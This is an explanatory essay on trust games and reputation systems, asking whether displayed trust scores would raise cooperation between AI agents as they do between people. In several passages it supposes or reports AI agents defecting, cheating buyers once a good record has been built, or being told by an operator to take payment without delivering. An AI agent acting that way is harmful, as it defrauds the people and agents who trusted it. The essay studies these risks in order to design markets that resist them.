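# Do displayed trust scores raise cooperation between AI agents as they do between people?

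## The trust game, and what a displayed trust score is

A trust score is a number that summarises how a person, firm or program has behaved towards others. It is useful mainly to strangers. People who deal with each other every week can rely on memory, but someone who buys from an eBay seller only once has no past dealings to go on, so eBay collects feedback from earlier buyers and shows everyone the total. Economists have built small versions of such systems in the laboratory. *Trust and trustworthiness reputations in an investment game* (Charness, Du and Yang, 2011) reviews a series of these experiments and concludes that people generally treat one another better when they can see how a stranger has treated others.

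The same problem now arises between AI agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists agent-to-agent commerce and financial trading among the uses developers are building agents for, and describes the possibility that agents with partly conflicting incentives may fail to cooperate as a prominent safety risk. Designers of agent marketplaces propose to let agents rate one another much as eBay's customers do, and a few public registries of such ratings already exist. It is an open question whether the ratings will raise cooperation between agents as they do between people, because an operator can quickly replace an agent's identity, the agent's conduct may vary with the task, and its motives come from training and instructions.

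### The experiment of 1995

Much of the human evidence builds on a single game. In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) put students in two rooms and gave each student $10. A first mover in room A could send any whole number of dollars, from 0 to 10, to an anonymous second mover in room B. The experimenters tripled this amount. The second mover then chose how much of the tripled money to send back, and the game ended.

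If the first mover sends M dollars and the second mover returns R, the first mover ends with 10 − M + R and the second with 10 + 3M − R. Together they hold 20 + 2M, so each dollar sent adds two dollars to the pair's total. A first mover who sends everything doubles the total from $20 to $40, all of which the second mover holds until they return some. The first mover then gains overall if the return is above $10, and the second mover gains if it is below $30.

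If both players care only about their own money, the second mover will keep the whole tripled sum, whatever its size, because the game ends there. The first mover foresees this and sends nothing. Both end with $10, when they could have shared $40. Game theorists call this predicted outcome the subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is the best available at every point where that player might have to choose.

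Berg and colleagues designed the procedure to remove the ordinary reasons for trusting someone. Each pair played once, could sign no contract and had no means of punishment. Players also had no reason to care what the experimenters thought, since the experimenters could not match people to amounts. Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro (2015) later repeated the experiment in *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*. To keep the amounts anonymous, they had players handle the money in private, let a recorder in the hallway see only envelopes, and had the first movers collect their returns from lettered mailboxes with a key.

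Even so, 30 of the 32 first movers sent money, according to *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a page of EconPort's online handbook on experimental economics. The average was $5.16, and five sent the full $10. Twenty-eight sent more than $1. Cox and Deck's *On the Nature of Reciprocal Motives* reports that 11 of those 28 got back more than they had sent, while the handbook reports 12. Twelve of the 28 second movers returned a dollar or nothing.

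Trust was common in the Minnesota experiment, but first movers lost about 50 cents each on average. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) reports that many later studies also found average losses for first movers. A displayed trust score might help, because a first mover who could tell in advance which partners would share and which would keep everything would have done very well in this game.

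### What "social history" showed

In the 1995 experiment's second treatment, 28 new pairs received a report on what the earlier 32 pairs had done, then played the same one-shot anonymous game. The report contained nothing about anyone's actual partner, so it was not a reputation system. It was like telling a new eBay customer what share of sellers ship their goods, but nothing about the seller they are buying from.

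| | No history (32 pairs) | Social history (28 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average sent | $5.16 | $5.36 |
| Average returned | $4.66 | $6.46 |
| First mover's average gain or loss | −$0.50 | +$1.10 |
| Average return on $5 sent | $7.17 | $7.14 |
| Average return on $10 sent | $10.20 | $13.17 |
| Second movers sent more than $1 who returned $0 or $1 | 12 of 28 | 6 of 24 |

These figures come from EconPort, with one correction. The page gives $4.56 for the average return without history, but its own differences imply $4.66. First movers sent only 20 cents more on average, although about half of them now sent exactly $5 or $10, the amounts that the report showed had paid off. Most of the improvement came from second movers, who returned more, but even that difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. There was clearer statistical evidence that returns tracked the amounts sent more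 closely.

The original finding has not held up especially well. Jiang and colleagues ran the sequence with one group in Montreal in 2007 and another in Irvine, California, in 2015, using nine pairs per session and showing the players in each new session the results of the last. Between the first session and the second, the average amount sent rose from $4.67 to $5.22 in Montreal and fell from about $5 to $2.67 in Irvine. Neither change was statistically significant, nor were the changes in what second movers returned. With nine pairs per session, the study could have detected only a very large effect, so its results are weak evidence against the original finding, though they don't confirm it.

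The trends over the five sessions are more suggestive. In Montreal the average return rose every session, from $4.29 to $9.38. In Irvine it fell to $1.29 by the third session and then only partly recovered. Jiang and colleagues think the Irvine students may have read the first report as a sign that nobody expected them to be trustworthy. If so, publishing a record can spread bad conduct as well as good.

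The basic willingness to send money is much more robust. In *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*, Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000) changed how they presented the information and used a questionnaire to prompt players to think strategically. To their surprise, nothing they tried reduced the amounts sent. In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. They found that how much people send depends on whether their counterpart is simulated, which bears directly on AI.

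As Cox and Deck point out, a first mover may send $5 out of generosity, with no expectation of getting it back, so the amount sent may not measure trust alone. To separate the two motives, researchers usually compare the game with a version in which the second mover cannot return anything. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, ran that comparison online with participants in the United States. People sent less when nothing could come back, so trust only partly explains what they sent. Second movers who received the money automatically did not return significantly less than those whose partner had chosen to send it, so what looks like repayment of trust may also be generosity.

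A first mover can use a score to judge what to expect from a partner, but a player who gives without expecting anything back doesn't need that information. A score could still affect such a player if they want to be kind to people who have been kind to others.

### Direct and indirect reciprocity

Direct reciprocity means treating a partner according to how they treated you, while indirect reciprocity means treating them according to how they treated other people. Direct reciprocity needs only memory, but indirect reciprocity needs some way for a stranger to learn of past conduct. Charness and colleagues describe indirect reciprocity as a chain: A does something for B in the hope that C, who learns of it, will reward A.

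Researchers often study the chain in the helping game, which is simpler than the trust game. One player decides whether to pay a cost so that another receives a larger benefit, and the recipient makes no decision. In the trust game, the second mover can repay the first directly, which mixes direct and indirect reciprocity.

The 1995 design deliberately excluded individual reputation, so it did not test whether displaying one raises cooperation. Later experiments tested this by having players meet a series of partners and see some information about each. One of these, published by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels in 2004, tested eBay-style feedback.

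### Three choices inside one display

A pairwise trust score is one agent's numerical rating of one other agent, not an average over many raters. Displaying it involves three separate design choices, and experiments described as testing "reputation" often differ on all three.

A trust score can draw on a log of past moves or on participants' ratings of each other. Most laboratory studies use software that logs each move and displays the log. Charness and colleagues, for example, let first movers see a responder's earlier choices, without anyone's opinion of them. Grudges can't distort such a log, but it covers only conduct that a computer can recognise. That is easy in a game with two buttons and hard when the question is whether a translation was any good. Participants can judge the translation, but they can also be careless, vengeful or in league with the person they are rating.

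Trust scores also differ in who sees them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five AI agents play ten rounds of various games. After each round, every agent gave each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short written assessment, and the software added these to the rater's private planning instructions for the next round. These are pairwise trust scores in the strict sense, but only the rater sees them. They can help the rater remember who broke a promise but can't warn other agents, so they support direct reciprocity but not indirect reciprocity. An eBay rating, by contrast, is visible to the seller and to every prospective buyer.

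The last choice is how much to compress the record. A display can show a partner's most recent act, the whole record, or a single number. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents can receive a summary of how consistently each neighbour's actions have matched its declarations. Software does the judging and other players see the result. The summary covers only honesty, so a neighbour that announces it will do harm and then does it would have an excellent record. Any summary has such gaps, but they are hardest to see in a single number. A seller who is scrupulous on small orders and cheats on large ones can have the same average as one who is slightly careless on every order.

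### Choosing partners and changing behaviour

A displayed trust score can raise cooperation in two ways. First, it can help first movers choose whom to trust, so that they send money to partners with good records and withhold it from the rest. This selection effect works even if second movers don't know that their behavior is being tracked and never change it. In a market, buyers can choose among sellers, but in a laboratory game that assigns partners, first movers can only decide whether to trust the partner they are given.

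The display can also give the watched player a reason to cooperate. A second mover who knows that the next partner will see the current choice may return money so that the next partner will trade with them. This incentive effect also requires the player to know about the display, expect further partners and care about what they will offer. It depends on selection too, because a good record brings no reward if nobody acts on it. Charness and colleagues likewise say that people must believe a good reputation will bring a reward.

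Charness and colleagues describe an experiment by Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009) that separated the two. It used a helping game of 80 periods, in which giving cost 6 and brought the recipient 15. Each participant's score, based on their last five decisions to give or not, was public for half the session and private for the other half, so the researchers could compare the same person's behavior in both conditions. Participants gave substantially more often while their score was public, which is the incentive effect. There was also some indirect reciprocity while the score was private, when giving could earn them nothing.

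If a displayed score works by selection alone, it steers trade towards partners who were already trustworthy without making anyone else more trustworthy. If enough partners have bad records, it could even reduce total trust, because first movers who would have taken a chance on a stranger now see good reason not to.

### What an LLM agent knows about its partner

An LLM agent is a program that chooses its actions using a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. The program sends the model a piece of text, called the prompt, and turns the reply into a move. Any information about a particular partner has to be in the prompt, so earlier rounds can affect the model's reply only if the program includes some record of them.

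Tewolde and colleagues use a typical set-up. In the prompt, they explain the game in ordinary language and tell the agent to maximise its own total points. In the reputation condition, the agent meets a randomly drawn partner each round and reads what that partner did in up to three previous rounds. In a fuller version, it also reads how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, how their partners had behaved before that, and so on. After every round there is an 80 per cent chance of another, so the agent cannot plan around a known last round. The prompts in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* likewise describe the state of the game and the relations between the agents, and some also include a statement that lying is allowed.

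For these agents, a display is a few lines of text, and its effect depends on whose prompt contains them. Selection needs a line about the partner in the first mover's prompt. The incentive effect needs a line in the second mover's prompt stating that later partners will see what it does now. An experimenter can supply either line without the other, which is much harder with human volunteers because they tend to guess what they haven't been told.

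The prompt can also give the model its motive. The students in 1995 had their own motives, and on average they sent half their money without seeing any score. A model instructed to maximise its own points is being told to act as the selfish player of the theory, who sends nothing.

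## What theory requires of a record and of the identity behind it

A record raises cooperation only if buyers can learn enough from it to risk their money and sellers lose enough by spoiling it. Both amounts depend on the payoffs. *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) uses a simple online sale. A buyer and a seller each hold 35. The seller offers an item for 35 that is worth 50 to the buyer and costs the seller 20 to supply. If the buyer sends the money, the seller can ship the item or keep the money without shipping.

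| | Buyer ends with | Seller ends with |
|---|---|---|
| No order | 35 | 35 |
| Order, shipped | 50 | 50 |
| Order, not shipped | 0 | 70 |

### When ordering and shipping pay

If the seller ships with probability p, ordering brings the buyer 50p on average, while keeping the money brings 35. For a buyer who cares only about money, ordering is therefore better only if p is above 0.7, which rules out a seller who ships two times out of three.

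Buyers who hate being cheated need even better odds. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *Trust among Internet Traders*, subtract from each player's money a penalty of r times the squared gap between the two payoffs. The buyer then orders only if r is below (50p − 35)/(4900(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the seller ships. With r at 0.001, p has to be about 0.73. In their classroom version of the sale, which had no records, 37 per cent of 30 sellers were willing to ship. At that rate an order brings back 18.5 on average, about half the 35 a buyer keeps by not ordering. The experiment was small, but it shows how far a record might have to raise a buyer's estimate of p.

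Suppose every buyer sees the record, and nobody orders again from a seller who has once kept the money without shipping. Each round is followed by another with probability d. Keeping the money gains the seller 20 today but loses it 15 in every later round, an expected loss of 15(d + d² + d³ + …), or 15d/(1 − d). Shipping pays if this loss is at least 20, so d must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. At that threshold, the seller expects one and a third more sales on average.

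If the seller finds a buyer in only half of the later rounds, at random, the future is worth 7.5d/(1 − d) and d must be at least 8/11, or about 0.73. A seller with few customers therefore needs a longer future to stay honest. Tewolde and colleagues gave their AI agents an 80 per cent chance of another round. In this example, with a sale every round, that chance would make the future worth 60, three times the gain from cheating.

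Passing these thresholds makes honest trade possible but doesn't guarantee it. If buyers expect to be cheated, they won't order, so no seller can build the record that would change their minds.

### A known last round

The seller's calculation holds only if there is always some chance of another sale. Suppose both sides know the game will last exactly ten rounds. In round ten the seller has no future sales to protect, so it keeps the money. The buyer foresees this and doesn't order. Nothing the seller does in round nine can then win it an order in round ten, so it keeps the money in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even a spotless record doesn't help, because the buyer already knows what a selfish seller will do.

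People don't usually play like this. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) pointed to many experiments in which players cooperated for at least part of the game, and explained this while still assuming that players are self-interested. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In their model, two players repeat this game a known number of times, and one of them thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's previous move.

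A selfish player now has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, since an unprovoked defection would reveal that it is selfish and end cooperation for good. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit, which depends on how much doubt there is about whether the player is selfish but not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, the players therefore cooperate in nearly every round.

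The same idea works in the sale. Suppose a few sellers always ship and the rest are selfish. In the last round, a buyer orders only if the seller is honest with probability 0.7 or more. In the round before, a selfish seller can ship just often enough that a shipment raises the buyer's estimate of its honesty to exactly 0.7. If the estimate starts at h, the overall chance of shipment is then h/0.7. The buyer orders if this is at least 0.7, which means h must be at least 0.49. Each extra round multiplies the estimate the buyer needs by 0.7 again, so with ten rounds to go, the buyer orders if at least 2.8 per cent of sellers are honest. If 10 per cent are honest and the game has 20 rounds, selfish sellers always ship in the first 13 and then sometimes cheat.

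There is some evidence that people behave roughly as the theory predicts. Andreoni and Miller tested it directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged it a good predictor. Doubt about the length of the game can have the same effect as doubt about the other player. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible once the number of rounds is even slightly short of common knowledge.

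But the original proof gives only a weak guarantee. Suppose the payoff is 1 for mutual cooperation, 1.5 for defecting on a cooperator and −1 for the victim, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a player uses tit-for-tat. The formula of Kreps and colleagues then rules out defection only while more than about 700 rounds remain, though they say their limits are loose. If the only doubt is instead whether one particular player enjoys mutual cooperation, the sole equilibrium is still defection throughout. If each player has that doubt about the other, cooperation becomes possible but not certain.

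The theory suggests that openness could make buyers less willing to order from an AI agent. In a game of known length, the agent is worth ordering from because buyers doubt that it only seeks profit. An operator who publishes the agent's model and its instructions to maximise profit removes that doubt. This would matter less in a market with no fixed end.

### The information hypothesis

In these calculations the buyer needs to know what the seller did, but not to whom. Bolton and colleagues call this the information hypothesis. It holds that trust and trustworthiness depend on the content of the record, regardless of whose experience it came from. They ask the reader to imagine a buyer who deals with the same seller every round but always forgets what happened, so the seller has no reason to ship. A feedback system that reminds the buyer gives the seller a reason, and it works equally well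 if the reminder is about someone else's order.

An LLM agent is much like that forgetful buyer, because it has only the information in its prompt. If the hypothesis holds, a line about another agent's purchase should affect it as much as a line about its own.

The hypothesis matters because online traders rarely meet twice. Resnick and Zeckhauser, whom Bolton and colleagues cite, found that 89 per cent of encounters on eBay over five months were one-off. *The Influence of Information Externalities on the Value of Reputation Building* (Bolton and Ockenfels, 2005) derives no difference between a fixed partner and a series of strangers in the trust game. But experiments with people have found a difference, including those in *Information value and externalities in reputation building* (Bolton, Ockenfels and Ebeling, 2011).

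One likely reason is that somebody has to create the information. Suppose half of all unknown sellers always ship and half never do. A buyer who will trade with a seller only once expects an order to return 25, so it keeps its 35. A buyer who will meet the same seller again expects to lose 10 on the first order, but has an even chance of finding a partner worth 15 in every later round. The trial is worthwhile if d is at least 4/7. Strangers who share a perfect feedback system may never start trading, because each would bear the whole expected loss from a trial while others got the benefit. The sellers in this example don't respond to incentives, which may also be true of some AI agents, because their conduct comes from training. If so, the hypothesis can fail even in theory.

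### Refusing a known cheat

So far only the seller has had a record. A buyer who refuses to deal with a cheat keeps 35 instead of ending up with nothing, and the refusal doesn't count against them. Punishment is harder when every player has a record, as in the helping game. The only way to punish a selfish player there is to withhold help, which looks the same as selfishness on a simple record.

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, explain the problem through image scoring, a theory that Nowak and Sigmund published in 1998. Under image scoring, a player helps anyone who helped at their last opportunity. The player needs only first-order information, meaning what a partner did. In a population of such players and others who never help, the helpers can persist as long as the chance of seeing a partner's score is greater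 than the cost of helping divided by its benefit. With a cost of 6 and a benefit of 15, as in the experiment by Engelmann and Fischbacher, that chance has to be above 40 per cent.

But say Ann refuses to help Bob, a known cheat. Next round Carl sees only that Ann refused somebody, so he refuses her, and she loses 15. She would have done better to spend 6 on helping Bob. If enough players realize this, they stop punishing cheats, and players gain by cheating.

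Second-order information would show Carl that Bob had himself refused to help, so Carl could treat Ann's refusal as justified. But Bob's refusal might have been justified too. To find out, Carl needs to know how Bob's partner had behaved, and then how that partner's partner had behaved. Bolton and colleagues point out that this can take an enormous amount of information.

The standing norm, which Tewolde and colleagues credit to Sugden, uses all of it. Everyone starts in good standing. In their version, a player loses that standing only by failing to cooperate when its partners are all in good standing, so a player can refuse to cooperate with someone in bad standing without losing its own. They prove that full cooperation can then be a subgame perfect equilibrium if the future matters enough and players can see the entire chain of past encounters. With first-order records, they prove only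 that it can be a Nash equilibrium, which means that nobody gains by being the first to cheat, but once someone does, punishing them may not be in the others' interest. Their experiments never showed agents more than four past rounds, so only the weaker result applies there.

A marketplace can create this problem by accident if it scores agents by the share of requests they accept, because refusing a fraudster then lowers an agent's score.

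### When a seller can change its name

Everything above assumes a seller that cheats must keep its record. Suppose a seller can take a new name for free and buyers trust it at once. It can keep the money, end the round with 70, and do the same again under another name. Honest selling brings 50 a round, so cheating earns 20 more each time. No value of d changes that, because a longer future only gives the seller more chances to cheat.

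*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how a community can sustain cooperation when its members can change their names. Random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player's payoff is 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. After every round, a fixed fraction of players leaves and newcomers replace them. All past actions are public, but only under the names players used at the time. If names are permanent, punishing whoever misbehaved in the last round is enough to sustain cooperation, but if players can change names at will, a player can defect and return as an apparent newcomer with no record of defection.

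In theory, a community can deter cheating if everyone stops cooperating as soon as anyone defects, but then a single mistake or a single vandal ends cooperation across the whole community. A more robust approach is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who defect against them at least some of the time. Anyone who changes names becomes a newcomer and has to go through this again.

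Distrust of newcomers also harms the honest ones, but Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one with such distrust. The community loses about 5 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation if players stay for ten rounds on average, and about 14 per cent if they stay for four. If the model applies to software agents, distrust of newcomers would therefore lose more of these gains when agents are short-lived.

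In the sale, newcomers could pay by shipping their first order free. A new seller then ends that round with 15 instead of the usual 50. A cheat who changes names gains 20 today and loses 35 next round, so shipping is the better choice if 35d is at least 20, which again means d must be at least 4/7. A discount wouldn't work nearly as well, because a newcomer paid 20 in advance could keep the 20, change names and repeat, earning 55 a round. The newcomer has to be the one who takes the risk. Friedman and Resnick cite a real case among people trading cards for the game Magic, where the trader without a reputation has to send their card first.

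Entry fees can also deter name changes, and unlike a slow registration process they needn't waste anyone's time. But a fee high enough to worry a rich cheat may keep out poor honest traders. Friedman and Resnick prefer what they call once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. A trusted intermediary certifies one pseudonym per person for each community, using encryption so that it never learns which pseudonym belongs to whom. Members can then distrust anyone without a certificate. This works because people are hard to copy, but programs are easy to copy, so for AI agents the intermediary would have to limit each operator, and not each agent, to one name.

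### Cashing in a good reputation

The seller in the example always handles one order at a time. In a real market, a better reputation brings more business, so a trusted agent has more to lose by cheating and also more to steal. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model this trade-off with AI agents in mind.

They describe a reputation by its level, F, which is how well clients have rated the agent, and its maturity, M, which is how much evidence lies behind the ratings. Both run from 0 to 1, and together they determine the volume of business, v. A perfect rating with no history behind it brings no business, and neither does a long history of terrible ratings. Each period the agent compares two options:

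- **Stay honest:** fv − C − c(q) + βV(next reputation)
- **Cheat once:** (θ − s)v − k + βV(reputation after cheating)

Here f is the fee per unit of business and θ is the share the agent could steal. If the agent cheats, it forfeits a deposit of s per unit and pays k to re-establish itself. C is the cost of having the deposit tied up. The agent puts effort q into its work at a cost of c(q), and better work earns better ratings. V is the value of all future business from a given reputation, and β is the weight the agent puts on the next period.

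A better reputation can make cheating more tempting. When reputations change very slowly and there is no deposit, this happens if θ, the share of its business that an agent can steal, is greater than f/(1 − β), the value of earning the fee f on the same business forever at a discount factor of β. Gatta and colleagues mostly simulate an agent that can either steal 70 per cent of the business it handles or earn a 6 per cent fee. If β is 0.9, the fees are worth 60 per cent of that business, so temptation grows with reputation. If β is 0.95, they are worth 120 per cent, so it shrinks. Even when temptation grows, the agent may not cheat, because honest work may still be worth more.

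How much an agent loses by cheating also depends on what happens to its old record. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for a given value of future business, a forced restart deters an established agent at least as well as letting it carry on with a damaged record. Suppose an agent's F and M are both 0.9 and each new rating counts for a tenth of the score. By their formulas, one betrayal with the worst possible rating cuts the agent's business from 0.90 to about 0.86, while a restart at the level they use in their simulations cuts it to 0.01.

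This is compatible with the worry about easily replaced names, because Friedman and Resnick's newcomers choose to restart, while here the market forces them to. A cheat who can choose will use either the damaged name or a new one, whichever is better, so a market has to make both a disadvantage.

A deposit, or stake, can also deter cheating. If the seller in the example has to put down 20 and loses it by not shipping, the seller gains nothing by cheating, even if new names are free and there will never be another sale. But someone has to decide whether the item was shipped. Friedman and Resnick note that entry fees need no such judge.

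Stakes also tie up money. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, an agent that always stays honest puts no more effort into its work when the stake rises, and may put in less. The stake makes each extra order less profitable, so the agent has less reason to earn the ratings that attract orders. Effort also tends to fall as the rating improves and to rise as the record matures. Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. With their usual figures and a 5 per cent cost of tying up capital, the stake must be roughly 62 per cent of the business handled to remove the immediate gain from cheating, leaving effort aside. A smaller stake could be enough if the agent cares about future business.

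These results all describe a model. Gatta and colleagues chose the simulations' formulas themselves and leave data from real agent markets to future work. They also leave out Sybil identities, which are multiple names that one party can run at once and use to praise itself.

### One name, many agents

Gatta and colleagues distinguish protocol identity from economic identity. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, gives an agent a lasting entry that clients can attach ratings to, but it doesn't establish which person or company will bear the consequences if the agent cheats. The distinction is useful because the agent behind a name can change completely overnight, a problem people rarely raise. There is little direct evidence on this, so most of what follows is argument.

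Suppose a seller has shipped 95 per cent of its orders and its operator then installs a new model under the same name. If the new version might never ship, the buyer has to multiply 0.95 by the chance that the update did no harm. The old record no longer justifies an order once the chance of a bad update exceeds about 26 per cent, because the result then falls below 0.7.

Conduct can differ widely between models. Tewolde and colleagues found that, without any record or other help, OpenAI's older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of their games, while the newer GPT-5.2 almost always defected. An operator who replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 would transfer a fairly cooperative record to a very uncooperative agent. Changing a setting may matter less. In the trust game with the fuller record, Gemini 3 Flash earned an average of 6.5 points with reasoning switched on and 5.6 with it off,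 but the margins of error were wide and earnings also depend on partners.

Copies raise the opposite problem, because several names may belong to one agent. If ten copies share the same weights and instructions, an order shipped by one is good evidence about the others, so a buyer would like to see all their records together. Pooling the records also changes the incentives. Suppose one operator runs all ten copies, each sells every round, and a single betrayal ends trade for them all. The operator then risks 150 a round to gain 20, so d needs to be only about 0.12. But the operator can also have all ten cheat at once, which gains 200 and raises the threshold back to 4/7.

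If different operators run copies of the same model, a pooled record is less fair and may deter less, because one operator's fraud harms the others, who had no part in it, and the culprit bears only some of the loss. The pooled record is also weaker evidence of how any one copy will behave, since identical models can behave differently under different instructions. An operator can tell an agent to fill every order while it builds up a record, then tell it to take payment without delivering, all without changing the model or the name.

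To predict what an agent will do, a buyer needs a record of the current model with its current instructions, and should discount older entries after any change. To deter cheating, the record has to follow whoever profits from it, which usually means the operator. An operator who could erase the record with every update would have the free new name of the earlier example. Friedman and Resnick cite work by Tadelis showing that the chance to sell a good name privately can keep its owner honest until the end, but after a sale, buyers may be relying on a record that a previous owner earned.

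## People with feedback, without it, and with a fixed partner

The sale in the previous section comes from an experiment Bolton and colleagues ran at Penn State University in spring 2002. They tested how much a public record increases trade between strangers, and whether it works as well as dealing with one partner throughout. Under the information hypothesis it should, because in both cases the buyer knows everything the seller has done.

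### Three markets

The 144 students were divided into three markets of 48, and each market ran in separate sessions of 16 people. Everyone played 15 rounds as a buyer and 15 as a seller, and knew from the start when the game would end. The payoffs were those of the earlier example, in cents, so a completed trade left each player 15 cents better off.

In the strangers market, no buyer met the same seller twice, and buyers saw nothing about a seller's past. The feedback market used the same rotation of partners, but before deciding, each buyer saw how many times the seller had shipped and a list of the seller's earlier decisions, latest first. In the partners market, the same two people traded with each other for all 30 rounds and took turns as buyer and seller. They saw the same display, although it only repeated their own past trades.

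In all of these markets, the computer recorded whether each seller shipped, rather than participants rating one another. The record was therefore truthful and complete, and took no effort from participants. Sellers also couldn't escape a bad record by taking a new name. Buyers got much the same kind of information as they would on eBay, but far more reliably.

### How much people traded

| | Strangers | Feedback | Partners |
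|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who ordered | 37% | 56% | 83% |
| Sellers who shipped when they had an order | 39% | 73% | 87% |
| Completed trades, as a share of all possible trades | 14% | 41% | 74% |

The shipping rates come from the companion paper by Bolton and colleagues, though the strangers' rate is 36 per cent in the main paper. *The Limits of Trust in Economic Transactions* (Bolton and Ockenfels, 2008) gives the shares of completed trades.

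The feedback market completed 2.8 times as many trades as the strangers market, and the partners market completed 1.8 times as many as the feedback market. If every possible trade had gone through, each participant would have earned $4.50 more than if nobody had traded. On average, strangers gained about $0.63 of that $4.50, people with feedback about $1.85 and partners about $3.33. Compared with trading among strangers, feedback raised earnings a little under half as much as a fixed partner did.

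The evidence that feedback made sellers more honest is stronger than the evidence that it made buyers more trusting. Bolton and colleagues treated each session as a single observation, because people in the same session affect one another. Nearly all the differences between markets were significant at the 2.5 per cent level, but the difference in buying between the strangers and feedback markets had a p-value of 0.08, even on a one-sided test. The companion paper reports this p-value as below 0.05. With only three sessions per market, the lowest possible p-value on a rank test is 0.05. The difference in buying had a p-value of 0.10 on that test, which implies that one of the strangers sessions had more buying than one of the feedback sessions.

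The feedback record didn't create much trust at the outset, but it largely kept existing trust from collapsing. People in the feedback market did not start out clearly more trusting or more honest than those in the strangers market. Among strangers, about 65 per cent of buyers ordered at first, but many lost their money and stopped. By the last round only one buyer in 24, about 4 per cent, was still ordering. (Bolton and Ockenfels print this as 0.04 per cent, which is impossible with 24 buyers.) In the feedback market, buying declined much more slowly and shipping held up.

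Feedback also made trade safer. A third of the people in the strangers market earned less than they would have if nobody had ever ordered, but nobody in the feedback market did. Two people in the partners market also earned less than that, and both had kept trying to buy from their partners without ever shipping them anything.

Buyers in the feedback market used sellers' records. They ordered 65 per cent of the time when the seller had shipped the last order, and 33 per cent of the time when the seller had not. This was sensible, because a seller who had shipped last time was more likely to ship again.

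### The last two rounds

In both the feedback and partners markets, trade was fairly steady through round 28 and then collapsed. Bolton and colleagues estimate that buying fell by about 30 percentage points in the feedback market and 21 in the partners market, and shipping also fell sharply. The drop began in round 29 because half the players, who alternated between buying and selling, were sellers for the last time in that round.

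The display and the sellers stayed the same in those rounds, so buyers could still see which sellers had always shipped. Only the prospect of future orders had disappeared. Most of the earlier honesty must therefore have come from the incentive to keep a good record. If feedback had worked mainly by helping buyers find naturally honest sellers, those sellers would have kept shipping and buyers could have kept ordering from them.

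The collapse also limits what a buyer can learn from a good record. Sellers who ship to protect future sales and sellers who ship out of principle can have identical records for 28 rounds. Buyers seem to have understood this, since they cut back their orders at the same time. Tewolde and colleagues avoided a known last round in their experiments with AI agents, but real agents will sometimes know that a contract is ending or that their operator is about to shut them down.

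Bohnet and Huck (2004), in *Repetition and Reputation*, directly tested what happens when the record disappears. They had 312 people play ten rounds of a similar trust game, either with changing partners and no record, with changing partners and a record, or with a fixed partner. Everyone then played ten more rounds with changing partners and no record.

| First ten rounds | Trusted, rounds 1–10 | Honoured trust, rounds 1–10 | Trusted, rounds 11–20 | Honoured trust, rounds 11–20 |
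|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing partners, no record | 32% | 30% | 23% | 18% |
| Changing partners, record | 43% | 55% | 19% | 18% |
| Fixed partner | 59% | 61% | 32% | 28% |

In the first ten rounds, the three conditions ranked in the same order as at Penn State. The record again had a clearer effect on trustworthiness (p = 0.02) than on trust (p = 0.08). But the gap between the record and fixed-partner conditions was smaller and not statistically significant.

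First movers in this game gained on average from trusting if their partners honoured trust more than 40 per cent of the time. With a record on display, partners honoured trust 55 per cent of the time, but first movers trusted them in only 43 per cent of rounds. Bohnet and Huck suggest that people may be too pessimistic about a record because its benefits are less obvious to them than those of a lasting relationship.

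Once the record was gone, people who had spent ten rounds with it were no more trustworthy than people who had never had one. A fixed partner may have had a more lasting effect, though the evidence is mixed. A marketplace probably can't use scores to establish good habits and then remove the scores.

### Why some sellers shipped anyway

Some sellers at Penn State still shipped in the final rounds, when it could earn them nothing. Bolton and colleagues note that a buyer who orders in the last round may be naive, but it's harder to say this of a seller who ships, because the seller knows there will be no more sales. Self-interest also doesn't easily explain shipping among strangers, since no later buyer would hear about it.

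The companion paper describes classroom experiments that help explain this behavior. In the original one-shot sale, 37 per cent of sellers were willing to ship. Bolton and colleagues changed the sale by giving the buyer an extra 70 whatever happened. A seller who kept the money now left both players with 70, while a seller who shipped ended with 50 and the buyer with 120. Shipping still added 30 to the pair's total, and ordering still put the buyer's 35 at risk, but only 7 per cent of sellers were willing to ship.

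In another version, a random device decided whether to place the order, so the seller had no act of trust to repay. About 33 per cent of sellers still shipped, which was not significantly different from the ordinary game. Most of the honest sellers seem to have shipped because they disliked ending up with 70 while the buyer had nothing, not to return a favour or increase the total. These were small groups of students, but if this explanation is right, this honesty depends heavily on how the payoffs compare and could disappear when the buyer is much richer than the seller.

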